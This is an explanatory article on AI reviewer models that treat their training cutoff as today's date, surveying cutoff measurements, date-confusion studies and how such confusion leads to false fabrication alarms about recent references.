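# AI reviewers that mistake their training cutoff for today's date

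## What a reviewer model knows about time

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that their developers collected up to some date. A model's training cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. People use a model long after its cutoff, but it has no clock to measure the time that has passed, so it may treat the cutoff as today's date.

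This confusion is especially damaging in a reviewer model, a language model that checks material from other people or programs and reports what is wrong with it. The material may be a manuscript and its references, a news claim, a piece of software or a computer system's log. If the reviewer mistakes its training cutoff for today's date, anything newer appears to be from the future, and the reviewer may report genuine papers, products or log entries as mistaken, invented or staged. These reports are false alarms. The opposite failure, leaving a real fault unreported, is a miss. Anyone who runs a reviewer has to watch for both, because telling it to accept everything recent would stop these false alarms but also let recent fabrications through.

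### From training data to daily use

A developer makes a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, computers adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts well which words come next in an enormous collection of text. Most of what the model knows about events comes from this stage. Post-training then shapes how it answers. This stage usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example prompts with answers to imitate. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports in its Transparency Hub that it pretrained Claude Opus 5.5 on large, diverse datasets and then gave it "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. Post-training can include some later documents, but it adds little to what the model knows about events.

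Testing and release take more months, after which the model's weights stay fixed. The weights are the same for a request in the first week of service and one a year later, and they contain no record of the time that has passed. Any indication of the current date has to come from the training text or the request itself.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's training cutoff as January 2026, its release date as 9 June 2026 and its earliest retirement date as 9 June 2027. Counting from the end of January, customers first used the model four months after its cutoff, and some may still use it sixteen months after. "January 2026" would therefore be a poor guess at today's date even for a model with no other information. A guess near the end of 2026, the middle of that first year of service, would be much closer on average.

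Other models have longer lags. Google's *Gemini models*, a catalogue from early 2026, lists a cutoff of January 2025 for the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, has the same cutoff. In September 2026 Google limited access to the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, and promised those people continued service until further notice. So a reviewer built on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and left unchanged could still be checking new work in December 2026, with knowledge that stops twenty-two months earlier.

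### Four kinds of cutoff, and the assumed date

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they rely on the declared cutoff, the one the developer states. Anthropic states two for Fable 5, a training-data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". Both fall in January 2026, but the two labels point to a real difference. People keep writing about a month's events for years afterwards. Much of the writing about the last months before the cutoff does not yet exist when the developer collects its data, so the model learns less about them.

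A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that it knows events well. It is often earlier than the declared cutoff, and it can differ from subject to subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* declares a cutoff of March 2026 and warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. The model's operator has no list of those domains. The model might recognise a new medicine from the fourteen months between those dates but not a new software library from the same period.

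A model's self-reported cutoff, the date it gives when asked, can be badly wrong. In *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described selecting GPT-5.5, asking for its training data cutoff and getting the answer June 2024. The user called that date completely wrong for a brand-new model and suspected that OpenAI was quietly sending the requests to an older one. The thread does not establish that. A more ordinary explanation is that a model generates this answer like any other text, and its pretraining data may contain plenty about the cutoffs of earlier models and nothing reliable about its own. Unless the developer supplies the right date in post-training or in the prompt, the model has little to draw on. A self-reported cutoff is therefore weak evidence about which model is answering, and an unsafe basis for deciding which references the model can judge.

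The assumed date is the date that a model treats as the present, whether or not it says so. Developers don't list it in specifications, so it has to be inferred from what the model writes, such as how old it makes a person born in 1990, which software version it takes for the newest, or whether it describes a conference in October 2026 as upcoming. A model can report its cutoff correctly and still get the assumed date wrong. In the same review, it can correctly write "My training data ends in January 2026" and wrongly write "this reference has a future date", because it has treated the end of its training data as the present.

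### How a date reaches the model

An operator can correct the assumed date with a supplied date, which is the current date given to the model in its prompt or by a tool. The most direct place for it is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application puts before the user's request. Whether a request has a system prompt depends on how it reaches the model. For example, Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness both through its API, the service on which developers build their own products, with no added instructions, and on its claude.ai website, where a system prompt applies. A home-made reviewer usually runs through an API. If its builder did not include the date, the model may well have none, even if the same model always receives it on a consumer website.

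A model can also get the date from its chat template, a less visible source. The template is the fixed text layout that software uses to arrange the messages before the model processes them, with markers for who is speaking. Some templates include a line for the current date, and some of these fall back on a fixed date when the software doesn't provide one. The model then receives a date that may be years old, presented as the current date.

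A model can also get the date from a tool, meaning an outside program it can call, such as a clock, a command line or a web search. But it gets the date only if it calls the tool, and it may not make the call if it has already assumed a wrong date.

The remaining evidence of the date is in the material under review, such as a manuscript's submission date and newest reference, or the timestamps on each line of a log. If the reviewer isn't given the current date, these may be its only sign that time has passed since its training cutoff, but they are hard to rely on because its task is to doubt the material. It may accept a forged date if it trusts the document, or reject a genuine one if it trusts its own assumed date instead. Getting the date from outside the material avoids that choice.

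Some models that are given the correct date still express doubt, in their reasoning or their answer, that it is real, and may treat it as a mistake or as part of a test. This is called date confusion.

### Declared cutoffs in late 2026

The table covers four models in service in the autumn of 2026. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a training cutoff of June 2026, and the Transparency Hub gives September 2026 as the release month. Google's record of API changes dates the general release of Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. At launch, OpenAI offered the model to a limited number of organisations and promised API access within days. An independent tracking page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, listed it as available through the API by 8 September. Where a developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the gaps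 are counted in whole months from the last day of that month.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Release | Cutoff to release | Cutoff to 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months | 8 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | early September 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months | 5 months |

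In the domains where the knowledge of Gemini 3.8 Flash stops at January 2025, its gap to December is twenty-two months instead of eight.

A newer model shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Anthropic also lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, so moving a reviewer from Fable 5 to its successor cuts the blind period from ten months to five. Cost can lead an operator to choose a model with a longer gap. For high-volume work such as checking thousands of references, people tend to pick a small, cheap model and then leave it running. One such model is Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, its training data ends in July 2025, sixteen months before December 2026. Its replacement, Haiku 5.5, has the same June 2026 date as the larger models.

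The cutoff can also change without any action by the operator. Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its model names ending in "latest" switch to a new model with each release. A record of which model answered belongs with every set of findings, because without it nobody can later work out which items the reviewer could have known.

### An example: reference 23

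Suppose a journal editor runs a reviewer model over a manuscript on 6 December 2026. The manuscript is about finding leaks in water mains by sound, and its reference 23 is a real paper that another journal published in September 2026. The reviewer's training cutoff is January 2026, the same as Claude Fable 5's. The editor gives it only the manuscript and an instruction to report any faults in the references, with no date or search tool.

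Reference 23 is a post-cutoff item: a paper, event, product or log entry that dates from after the model's training cutoff. A correct finding would read roughly like this:

> Reference 23 is dated September 2026, which is later than my training data. I cannot know from memory whether it exists. Please check it in a library index.

The false alarm reads like this:

> Reference 23 does not exist. Its publication date lies in the future, and the authors appear to have fabricated it.

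The correct finding does not clear the paper. If reference 23 were invented, the reviewer's memory would still contain nothing about it, and the same finding would still be correct. Only a record lookup, a check of the item against an outside register such as a library index or a package registry, can distinguish a real reference from an invented one. The wording of the finding matters because an editor who reads "I cannot know this from memory" will know to check the index, while an editor who reads "this paper does not exist" may assume that someone already has.

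In the false alarm, the reviewer applied a sensible rule to the wrong day. On 31 January 2026, a reference to a paper already published in September 2026 would have been a real fault, and an editor would have wanted to hear about it. Because the rule is sensible, the finding is hard to recognise as an error in a list with nineteen others, some of them sound, all in the same confident tone. An editor who passes it on has alleged misconduct by the authors over a cited paper that a two-minute search would have found.

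### Two other errors about recent events

Models make other mistakes with recent material, which the same manuscript can illustrate. If the editor asks what reference 23 reports, without giving the model the paper, the model might make up a finding, such as that the method located 94% of leaks. People in the field usually call this hallucination. If the editor asks for the largest field trial of acoustic leak detection so far, the model might give an outdated answer, naming a 2025 trial that was still the largest in January 2026, although a bigger one has taken place since. Anthropic's help page on training data warns users about this kind of error, saying that models may not know about events after their cutoffs and may give inaccurate information about them.

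In both of those cases, the model lacks a fact and supplies a wrong or outdated one. In the false alarm over reference 23, the manuscript correctly names the paper, its authors, the journal and the month, but the model rejects this information.

The difference affects what an operator can learn from a developer's published scores. Anthropic tests for made-up facts by asking its models questions on 41 subjects, with no way to look anything up, and marking each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Claude Sonnet 5, and also slightly more wrong ones. This test measures whether a model admits when it doesn't know a fact. It does not measure whether a model would call a true statement false when the statement comes from after its cutoff. A model could do well on the test by declining whenever it couldn't recall an answer, and still, as a reviewer, conclude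 that a paper's claim was made up because it couldn't recall anything about it.

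## How well models know the current date

A model that isn't given the date still writes as if it were some particular time. Researchers have tried to identify that time, mostly by indirect means. Some look for the point where the model's knowledge of events runs out. Others ask the model for its cutoff or the current year, or infer the year from its grammar. Nearly all of them compare the result with the training cutoff rather than the actual date, so a model can score perfectly on these tests and still be months behind on the day it is released.

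### Where a model's knowledge runs out

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measured language models' effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events since January 2021, about seven for each week. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items, grouped them by story and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft some 8,400 questions. They then checked the drafts by hand and kept only questions that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as the name of the man who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. This excluded questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

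Each model answers from memory and is told to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 then grades every answer from 0 to 2 by how closely it matches the reference answer. To check these grades, two people also graded the answers to 500 questions. Their agreement with DeepSeek-V3 was 0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

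The researchers then order the scores by event date and search for changepoints, dates where the average score shifts abruptly. Their algorithm, PELT, looks for the best way to cut the sequence into stretches with a steady average. More cuts always fit the scores more closely, so PELT keeps a cut only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. The researchers don't have to choose the number of cuts in advance, which is useful because some models' knowledge falls in several steps.

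xAI's Grok-4 scores an average of 1.67 on events up to 18 November 2024. Its score then falls in two steps, the second on 1 January 2025, and the share of questions it declines to answer rises from 6.5% to 77%. xAI declares a cutoff of November 2024, which matches the effective cutoff.

Claude Sonnet 4's average drops twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The second drop fits Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an initial round of training, with only selective additions after it. But a dozen other models in their results, from eight other developers, also drop in February 2023. A shared cause, such as a change in the questions or in the web text that all these developers collect, seems more likely than a coincidence in so many training schedules.

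Refusals make all these drops in score harder to interpret. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about recent events even when its pretraining data covered them, and declining lowers the score just as ignorance does. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions in the earliest period, 47% in the middle one and 95% in the last. The test therefore shows the date up to which a model answers well, which is what an operator needs to know, but the model's training data may run later.

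The table lists the measured drops for eight models alongside their declared and self-reported cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues give Grok-4's self-reported cutoff as October 2023 in one place and November in another.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Drops in measured knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
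| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | none | November 2024 | February 2023, July 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

### What models report about their own knowledge

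Models often misstate their own training cutoff, as a forum user found when the new GPT-5.5 answered June 2024. Grok-4's answer was about a year too early, and Claude Sonnet 4's was nine months too early. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, almost three years before its declared cutoff and two years before the drop in its measured knowledge. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave a date that was too late, November 2024, although its knowledge of the news drops off in July.

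A model that reports too early a training cutoff could do particular harm as a reviewer. If Grok-4 mistook its self-reported cutoff for today's date, it would treat a year of papers and events covered by its training data as being in the future.

Some models get their cutoff nearly right. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 for its cutoff, and it answered October 2024, one month after the September 2024 date OpenAI declares. They also measured where its knowledge ends and found that it was in the same quarter as the declared date.

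A model can also report its cutoff correctly because the prompt states it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found in *The Date You Didn't Set* that the chat templates of the Llama 3 models they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, contain a line with the model's knowledge cutoff. That may be why Llama 3.1 8B reports exactly its declared cutoff of December 2023, although its knowledge of the news drops in March 2023.

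Models are also poor judges of whether they know a particular fact. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, covering inflation and similar series, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They first asked a model to choose the right value from a short list. In a separate question, they listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing, and asked the model to choose again. The accuracy score excludes numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would score about 27% on the remaining facts.

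GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of these facts but claimed to know only 38% of them. It was still right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know. A reviewer's report that it has no knowledge of a paper or figure is therefore weak evidence that the item is newer than the reviewer's training data. Llama 3.3 70B instead overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023.

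The same Llama model's effective cutoff varies greatly by subject. In LLMLagBench, its last drop in performance on news questions comes in September 2023, more than two years after its knowledge of economic figures ends. The two tests also set different thresholds, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an operator whose reviewer checks economic data would be wrong to rely on the date from the news test.

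### Models in service in late 2026

The most recent measurements come from *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which has 200 multiple-choice finance questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese and half in English. The questions cover economic policy, industries, markets and individual shares. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The researchers fit a line to each model's monthly accuracy that starts at a high level, slopes down and ends at a low level. They call the first month at the low level the boundary. The effective cutoff lies closer to the top of the slope.

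Measured by the date of events, Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge starts to decline in October 2025 and reaches its lowest level in June 2026, the month of Anthropic's declared cutoff. A reviewer built on this model would therefore have progressively less knowledge of the eight months before that cutoff. The decline ends in March 2026 for market movements, in June for industries and in August for economic policy. The test detected no decline for the movements of individual shares.

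Its predecessor, Claude Haiku 4.5, has training data up to July 2025, but Anthropic says its knowledge is reliable only up to February 2025. Li and colleagues found a drop that month, from 37.0% in January to 27.2%. Their estimate is imprecise, because the date moved between July 2024 and April 2025 when they repeated the calculation on random resamples of the questions, and the model knew few of these facts even before the drop. If February is right, an operator who uses Haiku 4.5 in December 2026 should count twenty-one months of weak or missing knowledge instead of sixteen.

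Gemini 3.8 Flash reached its low level in March 2026, its declared cutoff, so finance does not seem to be one of the domains where Google warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. Two OpenAI models kept some knowledge past their declared cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra, with a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a cutoff of 16 February, both reached their low levels in June. Later documents in post-training might explain this, or some of the facts tested may have become public before the month assigned to them, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For Sol, the resampled dates run from March to June, so the true gap could be small.

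### Why the last months are thin

When a developer collects its data, people have not yet written much about the latest months, so models tend to know less about them. The public *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, by Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, lists Claude Opus 4.5 with a declared cutoff of August 2025. Its average score is 1.50 for December 2024, 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March. From May onwards it never exceeds 0.14. Some of this drop may be due to caution rather than ignorance, since the model may refuse more questions about recent events. Gemini 3 Pro's score falls faster, from 1.57 for November 2024 to zero for February 2025, around its declared cutoff of January.

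Another cause is the age of the text that developers collect. *Dated Data* (Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure effective cutoffs. It gave models versions of the same documents from different months and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. The version with the lowest perplexity indicates the month at which the model's knowledge of that source effectively stops. The method works only on open models because it requires the model's internal probabilities. *Dated Data* found that effective cutoffs could be far from declared ones. Pęzik and colleagues explain that this happens because fresh collections of web pages contain a lot of outdated text and developers' attempts to remove duplicates partly fail. A model may therefore be trained on many old copies of a document and only a few of its latest version.

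van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, provide a direct count. The Stanford team used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They searched the text for the word "In" followed by a year. OLMo 2 has a cutoff of December 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. These are the years that documents mention, not the years in which people wrote them, and a 2022 article may well discuss 2008. Even so, the present that a model could infer from sheer frequency would be more than a decade old.

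### Two tests of the current year

The Stanford team mainly tested what year a model assumes it is, using verb tense in one test and a direct question in the other.

In the tense test, the model receives a fragment such as "In 1960 there" and the researchers measure how probable it finds each possible next word. After 1960, "was" is the natural continuation. After 2050, "will" is. They add up the probabilities of the past forms, "was" and "were", and compare the sum with that of the present and future forms, "is", "are" and "will". The tense-implied year is the first year *y* in the tested range for which

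P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will).

If a model favours "was" for every year up to 2022 and "is" or "will" from 2023 on, its tense-implied year is 2023. The researchers call this the associative current year. The five verbs are enough to estimate it, since together they account for over 90% of the probability on average.

The other test measures the year the model states, which the researchers call the declarative current year. They give the model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", take its most probable answer to each, and round the average to a whole year.

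The tense test covered 13 base models, which have been through pretraining only, with cutoffs from September 2020 to December 2023. On average, the year implied by the test was off from the cutoff year by 0.85 years. It was right for four models, one or two years too early for eight, and a year too late for one. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years on the same models. For RedPajama 7B, which has a cutoff of June 2023, it gave June 2019.

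Adding a month to the fragment lowers the average error only slightly, to nine months. More than half of that error comes from one model, OLMo 2 7B, which gave January 2029. The method is precise to about a year at best.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found the same shift from past to present with other fragments, and with whole sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2024". But the shift disappears when the prompt contains no year. Four versions of OLMo 2 still preferred the past tense when given fragments like "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", although the event was more than two years after the cutoff. So the tense test measures a link between year numbers and verbs, and a model can have that link without applying it to events.

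The team also couldn't recover the year by asking the models about facts. They asked about 18 recurring events (for example, which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics) and compared each answer with what was true at the 2023 cutoff. Base versions of OLMo 2 gave the up-to-date answer 4% of the time. They named a real but older host, winner or office-holder 81% of the time, and made one up in the remaining cases. Fine-tuned versions declined to answer more than half of the questions.

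### How a model acquires its two years

The tense-implied year comes from pretraining. OLMo 2 has two pretraining stages, the second using a smaller and more carefully selected collection of text. During the first stage, the tense-implied year settled at 2021 for the model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 2022 for the one with seven billion. After the second stage it was 2023 and 2024, and later training left it almost unchanged. Two simple models that only counted how often each year occurred with each verb tense in the same text also implied later years after the second stage, moving from 2020 to 2024 and from 2017 to 2023. This agreement suggests that the language models pick up the year from ordinary patterns of tense in their data.

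Models start giving a consistent year during supervised fine-tuning. The base models gave scattered answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, with a probability of only about 5% for the chosen year. After fine-tuning, both model sizes answered 2023 to every prompt, with a probability of more than 50%.

To find out what fine-tuning contributes, the team repeated it on the one-billion-parameter model with altered examples. In one version, they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. The resulting model answered nine of the ten prompts with a year, which was always 2021. In other versions, they added a constant to every year in the examples, and the stated year moved by almost exactly the same amount. Adding 200 produced a model that gave the year as 2223. Fine-tuning teaches a model to give a consistent answer, and the years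 in the examples determine which one.

The two years also appear to rely on different internal mechanisms. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers looked for a single direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) that carries tense information. They copied the value along this direction from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another and checked whether the verb changed to fit. They found such a direction at the last part of the year number, across layers 4 to 22. A random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the same share in which the swap required no change.

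For the stated year, they switched off small parts of the network and measured how much the answer changed. The parts that mattered for "What is the current year?" differed from those for "Current year:", and the largest effects often came from the first word of the prompt, even when it was unrelated to time. On the tense test, the same method consistently identified the year number and the final word as important. This evidence comes from one model, and not finding a common pathway for the stated year does not prove that none exists. The evidence does fit the training results, in which either year could change without the other.

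### Attempts to move the year

The Stanford team tested whether supplying a date changes a model's assumed date as a whole, as operators hope, using versions of OLMo 2 1B and target years from 1900 to 2250.

The team's simplest method was a system prompt that read "The current year is", followed by the target year. After ordinary fine-tuning, the year the model stated matched the target exactly in 50.7% of the 351 cases. The team then fine-tuned another copy with a year in its system prompt throughout, so that it could learn to use one, and its stated year matched in 94.6% of cases. The prompt had little effect on the year implied by the model's use of tense, which matched the target in 1.4% of cases for the ordinary model and 1.7% for the second copy.

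The figures for tense are low partly because most of the target years were far away. A reviewer needs to move only a year or two past its cutoff, not to 1900 or 2250. The tense-implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 in these trials, so only those twelve targets could be matched. A rate of 1.7% is six matches in 351, or half of the twelve. Some of the six are probably luck, because a model whose tense-implied year is usually near 2020 will match a target of 2020 without moving. The study shows that a prompt cannot move the tense-implied year far, but it is weaker evidence about a shift of a year or two.

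The team also tested the models it had fine-tuned on examples with every year shifted. The stated year followed the shift in all eight models, but the year implied by their use of tense reached the target in only one, for 2029. It came within three years of the target for 2017 and 2041. *Set the Clock* (2024) and Google DeepMind's experiments on date confusion took a different approach and aimed fine-tuning specifically at the date.

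Finally, they edited the weights directly. They used ROME, which changes a single stored fact, on the stated year, and MEMIT, which changes many associations at once, on the links between years and tenses. Each edit succeeded on its target and left the other year roughly unchanged. The table shows the results for four of the eight target years, with the stated year before the slash and the tense-implied year after it. The prompt column is for the model fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt.

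| Target | Prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Edit aimed at stated year | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

A one-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards, so the researchers repeated the prompting test on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The percentages are the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

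| Model | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Three of the Qwen models always gave the supplied year when asked, yet two of them almost never adjusted their tenses to it. Larger models did not always do better. Gemma 3 12B stated the supplied year far more reliably than Gemma 3 27B, and two of the smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, did better on tense than on the direct question. The largest Qwen model adjusted its tenses for about half of the supplied years, many of which must have been decades or centuries from its cutoff. OLMo 2 1B did so for only 1.7%, so it remains possible that much larger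 models adjust more fully.

Qian and colleagues found a related result in GPT-5, a much larger model. Giving it an earlier date changed how it described its answers but not the knowledge behind them. They asked it to predict past economic figures, with and without an instruction to assume that the date was just before the month in question. The instruction reduced the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%.

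These results raise the possibility that a reviewing model could give today's date correctly and still treat a September 2026 paper as not yet published. However, no one has shown that errors in reviews occur because a model's choice of tense implies the wrong year, and the Stanford experiments cover only open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Choosing a verb after "In 2026 there" is also a much simpler task than judging a reference list, where a model can reason about the date it was given. A correct answer about the year therefore does not establish that a reviewer will use that year in its findings.

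### Frontier models without a clock

The evidence is informal for the large commercial models that people are more likely to use as reviewers. Opper, an AI vendor, publishes polls in which several models answer a question and can respond to one another's arguments. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, apparently from March 2026, five of ten models answered that the current year was 2024, two answered 2025 and three answered 2026. Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Flash chose 2024 and cited the Paris Olympics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 397B sensibly reasoned from their training cutoffs and the usual delay before deployment, but they allowed too little time and answered 2025. Two of the models that answered 2026, o3 and Sonar Reasoning Pro, cited timestamps in their input.

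In another poll, Opper gave options including 2025, 2026 and 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both chose 2025, and Opus described 2026 as a year that had not yet begun. A reviewer that made this mistake would think a genuine 2026 paper came from the future. When Opper asked for the year in a further poll, Gemini 3.1 Pro started with 2024. It switched to 2026 after GPT-5.4 cited a system date of 31 March 2026 and Sonar Pro noted that this day was a Tuesday, which matches the calendar.

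These polls are anecdotal. They record single answers, and the models evidently received different information, since some had a date or search results and others seem to have had neither. The polls also predate models such as GPT-6 Astra. But they show that well-known models of early 2026 could be one or two years behind, and that the same model could give different years in different polls.

In a September 2025 post that van Adrichem and colleagues cite, the software developer Simon Willison described asking Nano Banana, a Google image model with a documented cutoff of June 2025, for the key events of December 2024. He got the reply that the date was in the future. The model's assumed date was therefore at least six months before its documented cutoff, so an operator cannot assume that only items dated after the cutoff will cause trouble.

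Testing whether a model knows the date unaided is complicated by the chat template, which may give the model a date. Zahran and colleagues found templates that do this in open models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI, and in most cases the date is the current one. For the Mistral and IBM models they tested, the template inserts a date only if the caller provides no system prompt. None of the eleven widely used evaluation packages they audited fixes the date by default. They also examined 16 published papers that used a model with such a template, and none reported the date the model had received.

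The hidden date in a model's template can affect more than questions about time. Zahran and colleagues ran six open models on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following, changing only the date in the template. When they compared two dates in the range 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. In a test of what date a model assumes, a model that answers "2026" may have copied the year from its template, and only the complete text sent to the model can show whether it did.

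## How a wrong date becomes a false alarm

A wrong assumed date does no harm until the reviewer draws a conclusion from it. For reference 23, the September 2026 paper on leak detection, the reasoning can be written out in five steps:

1. The manuscript cites a paper from September 2026.
2. Today is some day in January 2026.
3. The paper's date therefore lies in the future.
4. Nobody can cite a published paper that has not appeared yet.
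5. The authors must have invented the reference.

Only step 2 contradicts the facts, and the model may never write that step down. A model easily takes that step when it places the present near its training cutoff, as the base models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested did. Step 5 goes too far even if the date is wrong, because the authors may have mistyped the year.

A reviewer can also make the same accusation for other reasons. The table separates three faulty inferences because supplying the correct date affects each one differently.

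| Name | The inference | What the reviewer lacks | What a correct date does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-date | "This date lies in the future, so it is an error." | Today's date | Removes the false premise |
| Unfamiliarity | "I have not heard of this, so it does not exist." | Knowledge of events since the cutoff | Leaves that gap as it was |
| Staged-world | "This world differs from the one I know, so it is fiction or a test." | Any allowance for change | May look like part of the fiction |

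### Dates that seem to lie in the future

Flagging a reference dated in the future is sensible, but a reviewer that is wrong about today's date can flag valid references too, as happened with reference 23. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of citation checkers, includes a future date among its fourteen kinds of faulty reference. It puts this kind in the easiest group because a checker that knows today's date can spot it without looking anything up.

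The error depends only on the date printed on the item, so it affects every item dated after the reviewer's assumed date and no others. An operator who sorts a batch of findings by item date should see the false alarms begin at a particular month. That month can fall before the training cutoff, as when Google's image model treated December 2024 as a future date.

If the prompt gives today's date as 6 December 2026, the model has no basis for treating September 2026 as the future, as long as it uses the date in its reasoning and doesn't just repeat it.

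### Names the model does not recognise

A reviewer given the correct date may still conclude that a paper doesn't exist because it doesn't recognize it. It can work out that ten months have passed since its training cutoff, but it still doesn't know what was published in that time. Qian and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 an earlier date barely changed what it knew. A later date can't add knowledge either. The reviewer may now write, "The date is plausible, but no such paper exists." This error is harder to catch than the original false alarm because it contains no obvious mistake about the date.

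*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models look for changes that nobody has mentioned. One request asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. An obvious candidate, Tony Hoare, had died in March 2026, after the models' cutoffs. In one version, the system prompt included the date, the model's cutoff, and an instruction to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive.

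With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided recommending someone who had died in only 26.5% of requests, although it was right 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether the person was alive. It ran no search for 68% of the requests. With more reasoning, it avoided the recommendation in 60% of requests, and GPT-5.4 did so in 94.5%. Recommending people is a different task from reviewing, but the result shows that a model may not check what has changed even when it has the date, its own cutoff and a search tool.

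Without a search tool, models have little information about events after their training cutoff. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models working from memory correctly judged between 45.7% and 58.4% of claims about post-cutoff changes. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on older claims to 48.74% on claims from after its cutoff. These figures count false alarms and misses together, so they show that the models lacked knowledge but not which error was more common.

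### What non-recognition is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a reviewer learns from failing to recognise a reference. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 2% of references are fabricated, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for papers submitted to conferences. Suppose also that the model fails to recognise every fabricated reference, 30% of the genuine ones from before its cutoff and all of the genuine ones from after it. The probability that an unrecognised reference is fabricated is

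P(fabricated | unrecognised) = P(unrecognised | fabricated) × P(fabricated) / P(unrecognised).

Before the cutoff, this gives

(1 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98) = 0.02 / 0.314 ≈ 6.4%.

After the cutoff, it gives

(1 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98) = 0.02 / 1 = 2%.

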